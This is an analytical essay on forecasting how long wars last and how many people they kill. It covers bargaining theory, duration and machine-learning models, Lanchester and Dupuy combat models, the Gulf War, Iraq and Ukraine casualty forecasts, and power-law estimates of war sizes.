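The main theory of why wars last as long as they do treats them as bargaining. Both sides suffer losses in a war, so two governments that expected the same outcome could both do better by settling on those terms without fighting. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 100. State A has a 60% chance of winning it, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 in a war. A can expect 50 from fighting (60 minus 10) and B can expect 30 (40 minus 10). Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

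The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that such deals fail for three reasons. Each side has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate that strength. One side may be unable to commit credibly to keeping the deal. The thing in dispute may be impossible to divide. Private information alone can rule out every deal in the example. If A believes it has an 80% chance of winning and B believes it has a 60% chance, A will not accept less than 70 and B will not accept less than 50, but there is only 100 to share.

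On this view, fighting ends a war by correcting mistaken beliefs, because it is harder to fake a victory in battle than to bluff in negotiations. Slantchev (2004), in *How Initiators End Their Wars*, tested the theory on 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991. The results supported its predictions that information gained during a war outweighs information available beforehand, and that greater uncertainty lengthens a war. Both findings imply that wars are hard to forecast before they start. The most useful information does not exist yet, and the wars that break out are disproportionately those in which well-informed governments disagreed about what would happen. A statistician with only public data is unlikely to know better than those governments did.

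Models could add battlefield events as a war goes on, but the data have been poor. Ramsay's *Settling It on the Field* (2008) used a US Army dataset of battles that was then the only one of its kind. The dataset mostly covers wars involving Western powers and Israel, and it leaves out naval battles. For the Russo-Japanese War, it ends with Mukden in March 1905 and omits the sea battle of Tsushima in May. It records more than twenty battles for Okinawa but only one for the whole war between Russia and Finland. In 2021, Eric Min published a newer dataset of battles in interstate wars from 1823 to 2003.

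Private information cannot easily explain the longest wars, because after several years of fighting each side should know a good deal about the other's strength and resolve. The political scientist Robert Powell made this point in 2006, and it has led many researchers to emphasise commitment problems. If one side expects to be stronger in five years, it cannot convincingly promise not to demand more then, so its opponent may prefer to keep fighting now. Alex Weisiger argues in *Logics of War* (2013) that fear of a rival's growing power lies behind the longest and deadliest wars between states. Learning more from the fighting does not solve this problem, so a model based on learning would tend to forecast too early an end.

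Commitment problems are usually worse in civil wars. Fearon argued in 2004 that a government facing a regional rebellion may offer autonomy while it is weak, but the rebels know the government will be tempted to take it back when it recovers. Researchers disagree about which side is less trustworthy. In Ciflikli's account, Powell sees a government that is gaining strength as the more likely source of the problem, while Isak Svensson thinks rebels are more likely to break a deal once formal talks have given them international standing.

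Civil wars also tend to last longer when more parties can block a settlement. David Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, gives several reasons. A deal has to satisfy every party, so fewer deals are possible. Each party has more opponents to assess, and each has a reason to hold out, because the last to sign can get better terms. The number of armed groups is therefore a useful variable, but a forecaster at the outbreak does not know how many there will be, because rebel movements split and foreign governments join.

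Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, offer a different challenge to the theory that wars end through learning. They argue that if fighting reduces uncertainty, it should tend to die down. Using yearly battle deaths for wars between 1946 and 2008, they found that fighting was as likely to intensify from one year to the next as to subside. But a yearly change can only be calculated for wars that continued into the next year. Wars in which governments learned enough to settle drop out of the data, as the theory predicts, so the finding is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears.

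### Does age itself make a war harder to end?

Ramsay sets out two different predictions from bargaining theories about how a war's chance of ending changes as it goes on. If battles gradually show both sides who would win in the long run, the chance of peace should rise over time. If battles mainly expose governments that were bluffing about their willingness to fight, the chance should rise at first, as the bluffers settle, and then fall, because only determined governments are left.

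Researchers have long disagreed about which pattern the data show. The question is hard partly because the hazard can fall with age even if no individual war becomes harder to end. Among 100 wars, for example, 50 might have a 50% chance of ending in any year and 50 a 10% chance. About 30 would end in the first year. By the fifth year, most of the quick wars would be gone and only about 13% of the remaining wars would end within the year, although each war's own chance had never changed. In true duration dependence, a war's age itself changes its chance of ending, perhaps because hatred deepens or the public tires of the fighting.

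Bennett and Stam found no duration dependence in interstate wars once their model accounted for strategy, terrain and the other variables. Clauset and colleagues found that a civil war's chance of ending falls steeply as it goes on, but they used no information about each war except its length. They estimated a hazard of 0.57 per year in the first four years and 0.09 after that, which means roughly a 43% chance of ending in a given year at first and 9% later. At the later rate, a civil war that reaches its fifth year would have a median of nearly eight more years to run. When they fitted a Weibull curve instead, its shape parameter (ρ above) was 0.36, far below the value of 1 that a constant hazard would give. The true rate after four years is probably even lower than 0.09, because they left out 35 civil wars that were unfinished when their data ended in 2008.

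These findings need not contradict each other. They concern different kinds of war, and much of the falling hazard in civil wars could come from the sorting in the example. A forecaster who knows only a war's age should use the falling hazard, whatever its cause. One who also knows that it is, say, a war of attrition in mountains should lengthen the forecast less, because those features already explain some of the war's survival.

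Clauset and colleagues also used their late rate to simulate the future of three civil wars still active in 2008. One was in Turkey, where the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, had been fighting the government since 1984. At 0.09 per year, the chance that the conflict would outlast 2024 was about 24%. The conflict did continue past 2024, and the PKK announced its dissolution in May 2025. One outcome with a 24% chance is not enough to reject the estimate, though a lower true rate would have made that outcome more likely.

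In Bennett and Stam's model, a war's hazard of ending stays constant as the war goes on, but it differs between wars with different strategies and terrain. The four scenarios for Iraq show how much it can differ. McRae nonetheless cites Bennett and Stam's result to support the claim that nobody can forecast a war's end with confidence partway through.

The choice of formula can also hide how a war's chance of ending changes over time. In a Weibull model, that chance can rise, fall or stay level throughout the war, but it can't rise and then fall. If it peaks after a few months, the model will average the two phases and may show no clear trend. Slantchev used a log-logistic model, which allows a peak. Ciflikli used t, t² and t³, which allow more complicated shapes, and found that the chance of ending rises at first and then falls in both civil and interstate wars. This resembles the pattern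 Ramsay expects if early battles expose bluffs, though sorting could also produce the later fall.

### Machine learning and joint models

Machine-learning methods learn from the data how variables combine, so researchers need not specify in advance that, say, terrain matters more under one strategy than another. To test this approach, Ciflikli fitted about 300,000 models across the 16 replicated studies. The thesis models duration by predicting, for each year of a war, whether it will end that year given the conditions at the time. The methods included random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each built on a different random part of the data.

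Ciflikli found that random forests greatly outperformed logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, on data held out from the fitting. In the average civil-war dataset, 87.5% of the rows are years in which the war did not end, so raw accuracy would have been misleading. Ciflikli instead measured how well each model separated those years from the years in which wars ended.

The best predictors were similar for civil and interstate wars, and most had effects in the same direction. States with more people, troops, military spending and income per head tended to fight for longer. Democracy, legal limits on the head of government and access to oil were associated with shorter wars, and gem mining with longer ones. These similarities offer some support for pooling the two types of war, which would ease the shortage of interstate cases. Pooling is less helpful if the many civil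 wars obscure differences in the few interstate wars, and Ciflikli found that some effects differed in direction between the two types.

Better yearly predictions do not automatically give better forecasts of a war's total length. To forecast length at the outset, an analyst would have to estimate troop numbers, spending and politics for each future year, and the war itself will change them. Bennett and Stam had this problem with two inputs in 2003, and a random forest with dozens of yearly inputs has it with most of them. The random forest's out-of-sample advantage is therefore most relevant for predicting whether a war now in its third year will end before its fourth.

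*Every Story Has a Beginning, Middle, and an End* (2015) jointly models the peace before a civil conflict, the conflict itself, and the time until fighting resumes, which most studies treat separately. Its estimator allows the three periods to depend on one another, so whatever made a country's peace fragile can also inform the forecast of how long its war will last. It also accounts for the possibility that some countries face no real risk of civil conflict, so that their long years of peace do not distort the estimates for the rest. The paper presents this joint approach as a way to improve predictions of all three periods.

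## Combat models and forecasts of military losses

Duration models are fitted to data on whole wars, whereas military planners more often estimate how many soldiers each side will lose in a day of a certain kind of combat, then multiply by the number of days. They usually forecast casualties, which in military usage means the killed and the wounded together. In the forecasts discussed here, the dead make up between a sixth and about a third of casualties, so reading a casualty figure as a death toll overstates the forecast deaths by a factor of about three to six.

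### Lanchester's square law

In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle with two equations:

dA/dt = −b × B

dB/dt = −a × A

A and B are the numbers of soldiers still fighting on each side. The coefficient a is the number of B's soldiers that each of A's soldiers puts out of action per hour, and b is the reverse. Combining the equations gives the square law:

a × (A₀² − A²) = b × (B₀² − B²)

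A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers of soldiers. Because these numbers are squared, an army twice as large as its enemy can win even if each enemy soldier is three times as effective. The law assumes that every soldier can see and fire at the enemy, and that the armies fight until one has nobody left, though real armies seldom fight to that point.

Suppose side A has 1,000 soldiers, side B has 800, and all are equally effective. When B has nobody left, the square of A's remaining strength is 1,000² − 800² = 360,000, so A has 600 survivors and has lost 400. In the table, A's effectiveness stays at 0.05 per hour and only B's changes.

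| B's effectiveness relative to A's | Winner | Winner's survivors | Winner's losses | Length of battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | A | 721 | 279 | 20 hours |
| 1.00 | A | 600 | 400 | 22 hours |
| 1.25 | A | 447 | 553 | 26 hours |
| 1.50 | A | 200 | 800 | 37 hours |
| 1.60 | B | 122 | 678 | 41 hours |

If B's soldiers are 25% more effective than A's planners assumed, A's losses rise by 38%. If they are 1.5 times as effective as assumed, A still wins, but with heavy losses. At 1.6 times, an increase of only 7%, A loses its whole army. Planners can't measure these effectiveness coefficients before a war, because they depend on how well both armies turn out to fight.

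### Daily loss rates and Dupuy's method

Staff officers often look up a loss rate instead of using equations. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson 2020) reproduces the table that the US Army used at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. According to the table, a division attacking a fortified zone loses 6.3% of its strength in battle on the first day and 3.2% on each later day. A division of 16,000 would therefore lose about 3,060 soldiers in five days, and six or seven such divisions would lose about 20,000. Army personnel planners forecast 20,000 casualties for the first five days of the ground war, but Anderson does not trace their forecast to this table, so the match may be a coincidence.

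The table's compilers relied mainly on the First World War and the Korean War. They did not account for which enemy was being fought, so an officer would get the same estimate for an attack on the Soviet army as for one on Iraqi conscripts. *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns* concluded that both the planners' methods and the simulations of the time failed to reproduce important patterns in real casualty data.

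Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel and military historian, tried to put the enemy back in. Dupuy's models compare the combat power of the two sides. In simplified form:

combat power = force strength × circumstances × combat effectiveness

In Dupuy's method, force strength covers troops and weapons, while circumstances include terrain, weather and whether an army is attacking or defending. Combat effectiveness covers leadership, training, morale and experience. Dupuy estimated it from how much better or worse armies had done in earlier battles than expected from their strength and circumstances. The method then adjusts historical casualty rates using the ratio of the two sides' combat power. According to Anderson, its main database holds 752 division-level engagements from the twentieth century.

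Before the Gulf War, Dupuy judged from Iraq's military record since 1941 that US troops were about twice as effective as Iraqi ones, and that control of the air would triple this advantage, according to a post-war report by his firm, HERO-TNDA (1991). He expected 435,000 coalition troops to face 480,000 Iraqis, a ratio of 0.9, so the coalition's combat power would be about 5.4 times Iraq's.

### The forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War

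Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. A US-led coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991, attacked on the ground on 24 February and stopped 100 hours later. Official US losses were 148 killed in action and 467 wounded, and another 235 service members died in accidents and other non-hostile circumstances, according to *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) by The Dupuy Institute, the successor to Dupuy's firm.

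Forecasts of losses in the Gulf War began appearing in September 1990. The political scientist Barry Posen based his forecast on Allied losses in Normandy in 1944 and Israeli losses in 1967 and 1973. Joshua Epstein, of the Brookings Institution, used a combat model. *The Military Option* (Aspin 1991) drew on hearings of the House Armed Services Committee, which Les Aspin chaired. The political scientist John Mearsheimer compared the two armies' tanks, training and air power without using a model. The official figures come from press reports and later histories collected in The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016).

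| Forecaster | Date | US killed | US killed and wounded | Casualties forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Security Council, as reported | September 1990 | No separate figure | 20,000–30,000 | 33–49 |
| Posen | November 1990 | 1,000 in the better case | 4,000–10,000 | 7–16 |
| Epstein | December 1990 | 1,049–4,136 | 3,344–16,059 | 5–26 |
| US Central Command medical staff, as reported | December 1990 | 7,000 | 20,000 | 33 |
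| Aspin | January 1991 | 500–1,000 | 3,000–5,000 | 5–8 |
| Dupuy, preferred scenario | January 1991 | 1,154 | 5,759 | 9 |
| Mearsheimer | January and February 1991 | Under 1,000 | No figure | Not applicable |
| Army personnel planners | February 1991 | No separate figure | 20,000 in five days | 33 |
| **Actual** | | **148** | **615** | |

Every numerical casualty forecast was at least five times too high, and the official ones were the least accurate. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* defends the outside analysts because nearly all of them correctly expected a short war with far fewer US casualties than Vietnam or Korea. That was useful in a debate full of comparisons with Vietnam, but less useful to a member of Congress whose vote depended on whether there would be 5,000 casualties or 600.

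Mearsheimer (1991) made the best forecast. *Liberation in Less Than a Week* predicted a ground war of under a week and probably fewer than 1,000 dead, and both predictions were correct. But an upper limit is easier to get right than a specific number, since "fewer than 1,000" would also have been correct with 900 dead. Some of the reasoning was also wrong, because Mearsheimer expected the breakthrough at the border to be the only large battle. The conscripts there surrendered in large numbers, and the heaviest fighting came two days later, against Iraq's elite Republican Guard.

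Sources give different versions of Dupuy's forecast. Aspin, writing less than four weeks after Dupuy's testimony to the committee, reported that Dupuy had forecast 9,000 casualties for an attack that enveloped the Iraqi positions and 18,000 for a frontal one. Dupuy's book of January 1991 covered five scenarios, and The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) shows that the book's totals ran from 380 to 16,645. Anderson gives its forecast as 3,337 and adds that Dupuy told Congress to expect no more than 2,000, which contradicts Aspin's much earlier account. Dupuy's own firm gave the figure in the table, 5,759, less than three weeks after the war. The method will look far more accurate to a reader who picks the lowest version after the war than to one who picks Aspin's.

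Dupuy forecast that the war would last 30 to 42 days, which was almost exact, since it lasted 42 or 43 depending on how one counts. The forecast was this close because two errors cancelled out. Dupuy expected 10 to 14 days of ground fighting, about three times the actual length, and did not foresee 38 days of bombing.

Forecasts of Iraqi losses were no better. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), US government analysts had calculated that a six-week bombardment would kill up to 120,000 Iraqi soldiers. After the war, Dupuy estimated 30,000 to 40,000 Iraqi dead, and a later tally puts Iraqi military deaths from the whole war at 20,000 to 26,000.

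### Why the forecasts were too high

Some of the official forecasts were for an attack that never took place. The early figures probably assumed a frontal attack on Kuwait by a single Army corps and a Marine force. Partly because of the casualties expected from such an attack, the administration approved a larger force and a wide flanking move through the desert. An alarming forecast that leads a government to change its plan will look wrong afterwards, even if it was right about the original plan.

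Forecasters also had reasons to predict high casualties. Edward Luttwak, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had told the Senate that thousands of Americans would die in a ground invasion. After the war, he told a reporter that this had not been a real forecast, because "you only make forecasts when they are conducive to your advocacy" (The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991)). Medical planners had a better reason, since too few hospital beds is worse than too many. Anderson reports that the Army Reserve prepared 10,000 beds, and that the Army and Navy cancelled $323 million in supply and fuel contracts by June 1991.

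The models also had the wrong inputs. Dupuy had assumed 480,000 Iraqi soldiers. The US Air Force's later survey found only 336,000 in and near Kuwait in January, and after desertions and bombing, 200,000 to 220,000 were left to face the ground attack. The coalition had about 540,000 troops, more than Dupuy had assumed. Putting these numbers into Dupuy's simplified calculation raises the coalition's advantage from 5.4 to 1 to about 15 to 1.

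Dupuy's firm reran its model with post-war information on the bombing, the surprise achieved and the Iraqis' fighting quality. The rerun gave 496 casualties for the ground war, against an actual figure that the firm put at 423. But the firm's own breakdown of the actual figure, 95 killed and 368 wounded, adds up to 463, so the rerun was closer than the firm claimed. The rerun is still weak evidence that the model can forecast losses, because Dupuy chose a new value for the Iraqis' effectiveness after seeing how they had fought, and a model with an adjustable effectiveness factor can be made to match almost any result.

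Epstein also blamed the inputs, and told the Seattle newspaper that the Iraqis hadn't resisted: "If war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Stephen Biddle, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, shows that this is only partly true. He estimated that 600 to 2,000 Iraqi tanks fought back. The German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. Yet 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops died, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967.

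Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes and US technology multiplied each other's effects. The Republican Guard piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The piles could not stop a tank round, and they showed US crews with thermal sights where to aim. Iraqi crews had learned during weeks of bombing to stay out of their vehicles, and their forward posts gave no warning of the ground attack, so some Iraqi tanks were probably empty when US forces opened fire.

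To test this, Biddle used an Army simulation of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which a US cavalry regiment destroyed a Republican Guard brigade. In different runs, he corrected the Iraqi errors, removed US technology or made the US advance less orderly.

| Iraqi errors | US technology and skill | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning, as in the real battle | As in the real battle | 2 |
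| No warning only | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Poor positions only | As in the real battle | About 2 |
| Neither | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
| Both | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions only | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Both | No thermal sights, no air supremacy | 40 |
| Both | Disorderly advance | More than 25 |

Correcting either Iraqi error alone would have saved few Iraqi tanks and barely increased American losses, but if the Iraqis had corrected both, the American regiment would have lost more than 70% of its vehicles. A Lanchester coefficient derived from the quality of each side's weapons can't capture this, because the value of a thermal sight depends on what the enemy does. On Biddle's account, the pre-war forecasts might have been about right, or even too low, against a more skilled army.

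Other analysts disagree, and Biddle (1997) summarises their objections in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. Daryl Press argues that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough. Press cites a battle at the Burqan oil field, where Marines without the latest equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, and another at Wadi Al Batin, where advanced US tanks won at close range. Thomas Keaney gives more weight to air power, and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts to the coalition's better knowledge of where both sides' forces were. Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, stresses the Iraqis' poor morale and complains that many military commentators barely mentioned it.

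Biddle replies that Press explains why the victory was lopsided, but not why the loss rate was ten times lower than in earlier lopsided victories. The Marines at Burqan were also mostly defending, which normally leads to far fewer losses than attacking prepared positions. Both are good answers to Press. The simulation is weaker support, because it models a single battle and is itself a combat model, and the reliability of such models is in question.

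The dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems, because skill, morale and surprise all concern how the enemy would behave, and planners in 1990 knew much more about Iraq's tanks than about its crews. Biddle noted in 1996 that researchers had never systematically studied the skills of national armies. Until they do, planners have to rely on judgment for the most important input to their forecasts.

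### Bosnia and the Iraqi insurgency

In 1995, as NATO prepared to send peacekeepers to Bosnia, the Dupuy Institute gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff an estimate of likely US casualties. According to the institute, a senior Army research office had told the Joint Chiefs that no method existed for forecasting losses in such an operation. The institute knows of no competing forecast except vague warnings of another Vietnam, and it counts its own estimate as a success. But the peacekeepers arrived after a peace agreement and met little armed resistance, so anyone who expected few deaths would also have done well.

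Iraq was a harder test. The Army commissioned an estimate in 2004, when Sunni and Shia uprisings were spreading. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the Iraqi Insurgency* (2016) explains that the researchers selected 28 earlier conflicts as a reference class. All took place after the Second World War and lasted more than a year, and in each, a developed country sent troops to a developing one to support or set up a government and faced local guerrillas. The researchers compared these conflicts on ten factors, including the country's area and population, the length of its borders, the size of each side's forces and outside support for the insurgents. Iraq fell into the worst category on nine of the ten.

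The final forecast, made in January 2005, was that the war would last about ten years and might kill 5,000 to 10,000 Americans, or more. By the US withdrawal in December 2011, after 8.7 years, 4,485 Americans had died, 3,436 of them in combat. The duration forecast was 15% too long, about as accurate as Bennett and Stam's. The death toll was just below the bottom of the forecast range, and the middle of the range was 1.7 times the actual toll. The head of another research organisation had told the institute that the United States would lose fewer than 2,000 dead and leave within a couple of years, and that forecast was much further off.

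Extrapolating the war's early death rate forecasts deaths nearly as well. When the institute made its first estimate, in December 2004, the war had killed 1,335 Americans in 21 months, or about 64 a month. Ten years at that pace would give about 7,600 deaths, close to the middle of the institute's range. The comparison with past insurgencies was useful because it showed that the war would probably last a decade, while some officials expected American forces to leave in two years.

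### Is the institute three for three?

Christopher Lawrence, director of The Dupuy Institute, likes to claim that the institute is "three-for-three" in published predictions that were "fundamentally correct", based on its forecasts for the Gulf, Bosnia and Iraq. He adds that each forecast was either the closest public estimate or almost exactly right (The Dupuy Institute).

The record doesn't support this for the Gulf. Aspin's range was closer than Dupuy's preferred scenario on both deaths and casualties, and Mearsheimer's limit of 1,000 dead was below Dupuy's 1,154. Dupuy had said the estimates would probably be accurate to within 50%, but the institute acknowledged in its own review that US casualties fell below that margin. In Iraq, the number of deaths also fell outside the forecast range. The institute therefore missed the casualty ranges it had stated in advance in two of its three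 cases, and its claim to success depends on a looser standard that it chose and applied itself.

Even if all three forecasts were right, they would prove little. Lawrence calculates that a forecaster with a 50% chance of being right each time would get three in a row 12.5% of the time, one with a two-thirds chance 30% of the time, and one with a one-in-three chance 4% of the time. Outside these cases, there is some evidence in the institute's favour, as witnesses told Aspin's committee that Dupuy had forecast casualty rates in the 1989 US invasion of Panama extremely accurately. The fairest reading is that the method beat the official forecasts in the Gulf by a wide margin and was roughly right about Iraq, which is a better record than most, though it covers very few wars.

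### Losses in Ukraine

The Gulf forecasts were far too high, but the main pre-war forecast for Ukraine was far too low. In early February 2022, US officials estimated that a full-scale Russian invasion would kill 5,000 to 25,000 Ukrainian soldiers and 3,000 to 10,000 Russian ones, according to press reports at the time. They also thought Kyiv could fall within days. By August 2023, US officials estimated that up to 120,000 Russian soldiers had died, 12 times the top of the forecast range, and about 70,000 Ukrainian soldiers, nearly 3 times the top of the range. Neither government publishes its full losses, so these death tolls are estimates.

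The pre-war forecast looked sound at first. Three weeks into the invasion, US officials estimated that about 7,000 Russian soldiers had died, which was within the forecast range. If Kyiv had fallen and the fighting had stopped, the forecast might have seemed impressive.

Total losses are roughly the daily rate multiplied by the number of days, and in 2022 forecasts were further off on the number of days. Seven thousand Russian deaths in the first three weeks is about 333 a day. Over the 540 days to mid-August 2023, that rate would give 180,000 Russian dead, 1.5 times the US estimate. The same calculation for Iraq, using the war's full length of 105 months, gives 6,675 American dead, also 1.5 times the actual toll. In both wars, a planner who knew the length and extended the early loss rate would have made a much more accurate forecast than the pre-war estimate for Ukraine or the official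 forecasts for the Gulf. But nobody knows a war's length in advance, and there is no loss rate to extend before the first weeks of fighting.

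## Why the death toll of a new war is so uncertain

A forecaster with no loss rate to extrapolate can still look up the death tolls of earlier wars, but these vary far more than the wars' lengths do. On the Correlates of War list, the longest interstate war lasted 27 times as long as the median one. The deadliest was the Second World War. Clauset and colleagues put its toll at 16,634,907, about 2,100 times the median of 7,900.

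### The power law of war sizes

Richardson argued in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a simple curve called a power law. The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman found the same pattern in newer data in 2003. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, restates estimates first published in 2018, which come from the 95 interstate wars on the Correlates of War list that began between 1823 and 2003. The law gives the probability that a war kills x combatants:

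Pr(x) ∝ x^(−α), for x ≥ x_min

The exponent α sets how quickly large wars become rare, and x_min is the size above which the law holds. For a war that passes x_min, the chance that its final toll exceeds x is:

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

Clauset estimates x_min at 7,061 battle deaths, which 51 of the 95 wars reached, and α at 1.53 ± 0.07. The curve fits well, since 78% of the datasets Clauset simulated from it matched it less closely than the real wars did. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports exponents between about 1.5 and 1.7 across several studies, depending on the dates and types of war.

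With α at 1.53, a war that passes the threshold has a 30% chance of killing more than ten times the threshold number (10^−0.53 = 0.30), or 70,610 people. It has a 9% chance of killing more than a hundred times that number, or 706,100. The median toll is about 26,000. These probabilities are the same from any starting toll above the threshold. A war that has killed 20,000 combatants has a 30% chance of passing 200,000, and one that has killed 200,000 has the same chance of passing 2 million. If a forecaster knows only the toll so far, the median final toll is always 3.7 times that figure.

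Before the war in Ukraine, the US forecast that 8,000 to 35,000 soldiers would die on the two sides combined. A later estimate was up to 190,000. After the power-law odds are multiplied by 51/95 to include wars that never reach the threshold, an interstate war has a 23% chance of killing more than 35,000 combatants and a 9% chance of killing more than 190,000. These odds would have shown that nearly a quarter of wars exceed the top of the US range, though they could not have identified Ukraine as one of the 9%. If nothing else is known about a war, the 80% interval runs from about 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for the list, to about 170,000.

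A forecaster usually knows more than that, such as the size of the countries involved, but the range of plausible tolls is still wide. Clauset and colleagues simulated civil wars beginning in 2025 or 2060 in four countries, using each country's population and the history of civil wars since 1946. The most likely toll was around 50,000 battle deaths in China and India and around 10,000 in the United States and Nigeria. In all four countries, most of the simulated tolls ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

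The curve is less reliable for wars larger than any on record. It sets no upper limit on a war's size, and other heavy-tailed curves, such as the lognormal, fit the same wars about as well but give different odds for the largest. In the Nautilus interview *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*, Clauset discussed a calculation that gives a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths. Clauset warned against treating this as a prediction, and said the absence of such a war from human history suggests that the pattern of the past 200 years did not hold earlier.

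### Why averages of past wars mislead

If no war can kill more than H people, the mean toll of wars above the threshold is roughly:

mean ≈ [(α − 1) / (2 − α)] × x_min × [(H / x_min)^(2 − α) − 1]

If α is 1.53 and the upper limit H is the toll of the Second World War, the mean death toll is about 300,000. If H is 8 billion, roughly the world's population, the mean is about 5.6 million. Without a limit, the mean is finite only if α is above 2. At lower values, including 1.53, and at 2 itself, the mean is infinite because the largest wars are not rare enough to offset their death tolls.

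An average of past wars therefore depends mainly on whether the sample includes a very large one. The Second World War alone adds about 175,000 deaths to the average of the 95 wars, which is 22 times the toll of the median war. Even the 38 interstate wars since 1946 averaged 93,334 battle deaths, according to Clauset and colleagues. Using that average as a forecast would overestimate the toll of a typical war about twelvefold.

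Yet the same average may be too low as an estimate of the long-run mean. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the first century AD that each killed at least 3,000 soldiers and civilians. The tail was so heavy that the mean appeared to be infinite. Since no war can kill more people than exist, they set a limit of 7.2 billion deaths, transformed the data to remove that limit, fitted a heavy-tailed curve, and converted the result back. With each toll scaled to today's population, the mean for large conflicts was between 1.85 and 2.9 times the historical average, depending on the threshold.

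Cirillo and Taleb's data are poor for early wars. For example, the usual figure of 13 million dead for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high. But when Cirillo and Taleb varied the tolls within the range of historians' estimates and randomly removed conflicts, the shape of the tail barely changed. The size of the correction is less certain, because it depends on extending the curve far beyond any toll on record, and no conflict in their data killed more than 19% of the world's population.

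A government insuring against every war of the next century needs the mean death toll, even though it is uncertain. For a decision about a particular war, the median and the chances of exceeding a few specified death tolls are more useful.

### Have large wars become rarer?

All these odds assume that nineteenth-century wars are still a fair guide. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the world has gradually become more peaceful. He called the period since the Second World War the "Long Peace" because wars between states had declined, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Pinker accepted that war sizes have a heavy tail, but critics reply that a heavy tail can produce long quiet periods by chance.

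Clauset tested whether the lower frequency of large wars since 1940 could be due to luck, counting a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 combatants. Nineteen such wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the real start dates but drawing each war's size at random from the whole record. In 62% of them, some 64-year period had five or fewer large wars. The lower frequency would have to last about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. Cirillo and Taleb similarly argue that several decades without a conflict that kills at least 5 million people prove little, because such conflicts came 93 years apart on average.

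The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also found no decline. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculated that a war that passes 1,000 battle deaths has roughly an even chance of being as deadly to the forces involved as the 1990 Iraq war, which killed between 20,000 and 35,000 of their members, and a 2% chance of matching the First World War. The even chance is misleading as a forecast of deaths, since only a quarter of the wars on the Correlates of War list killed 26,625 or more. The difference is probably because Braumoeller mainly measured deaths relative to the population of the countries fighting.

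Nils Lid Hjort, a statistician, reached a different conclusion from the same 95 wars in a 2018 University of Oslo blog post. The median war killed 11,808 combatants before 1945 and 5,330 afterwards. Among the wars above Clauset's threshold, Hjort found the clearest break in February 1965, early in the Vietnam War, with an exponent of 1.45 before it and 1.93 after it. A test comparing the two periods gave a p-value of 0.007, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if nothing had changed. But that test assumes the date was chosen in advance, and Hjort picked 1965 because the difference was greatest there. Hjort's general test for a break at any date was not significant, and a version designed to be more sensitive gave a p-value of 0.06.

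Later studies have mostly settled on a different date. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled all the wars instead of only the largest and found that the most likely turning point was 1950. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found breaks around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994.

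A fall in the number of wars does not change the likely toll of a war that has already begun, so a forecaster needs to know whether wars have become fewer, smaller or both. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel offer the best evidence that wars have become fewer in *After the Hemoclysm*. They argue that the Correlates of War list makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful because it leaves out many wars in which Britain or France did not recognise one side as a state. Their alternative, Project Mars, lists 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. At the pre-1950 rate, about 82 wars would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did, a gap that would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand times.

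The evidence that wars have become smaller is much weaker in these data. Of the 49 wars after 1950, 28 killed more soldiers than the median war of the whole period. The typical war killed more soldiers after 1950 than before, though fewer relative to world population. The evidence that the very largest wars have become less frequent is ambiguous. Spagat and colleagues point out that their test includes so few of these wars that it would often miss a real decline. The same caution applies to Clauset's result.

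The table shows how much Hjort's break would change a forecast for a war that has passed 7,061 battle deaths.

| Exponent | Wars covered | Median toll | Chance of passing 70,610 | Chance of passing 706,100 | Chance of exceeding the Second World War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 1823 to early 1965 | 33,000 | 35% | 13% | 3% |
| 1.53 | 1823 to 2003 | 26,000 | 30% | 9% | 1.6% |
| 1.93 | 1965 to 2003 | 15,000 | 12% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

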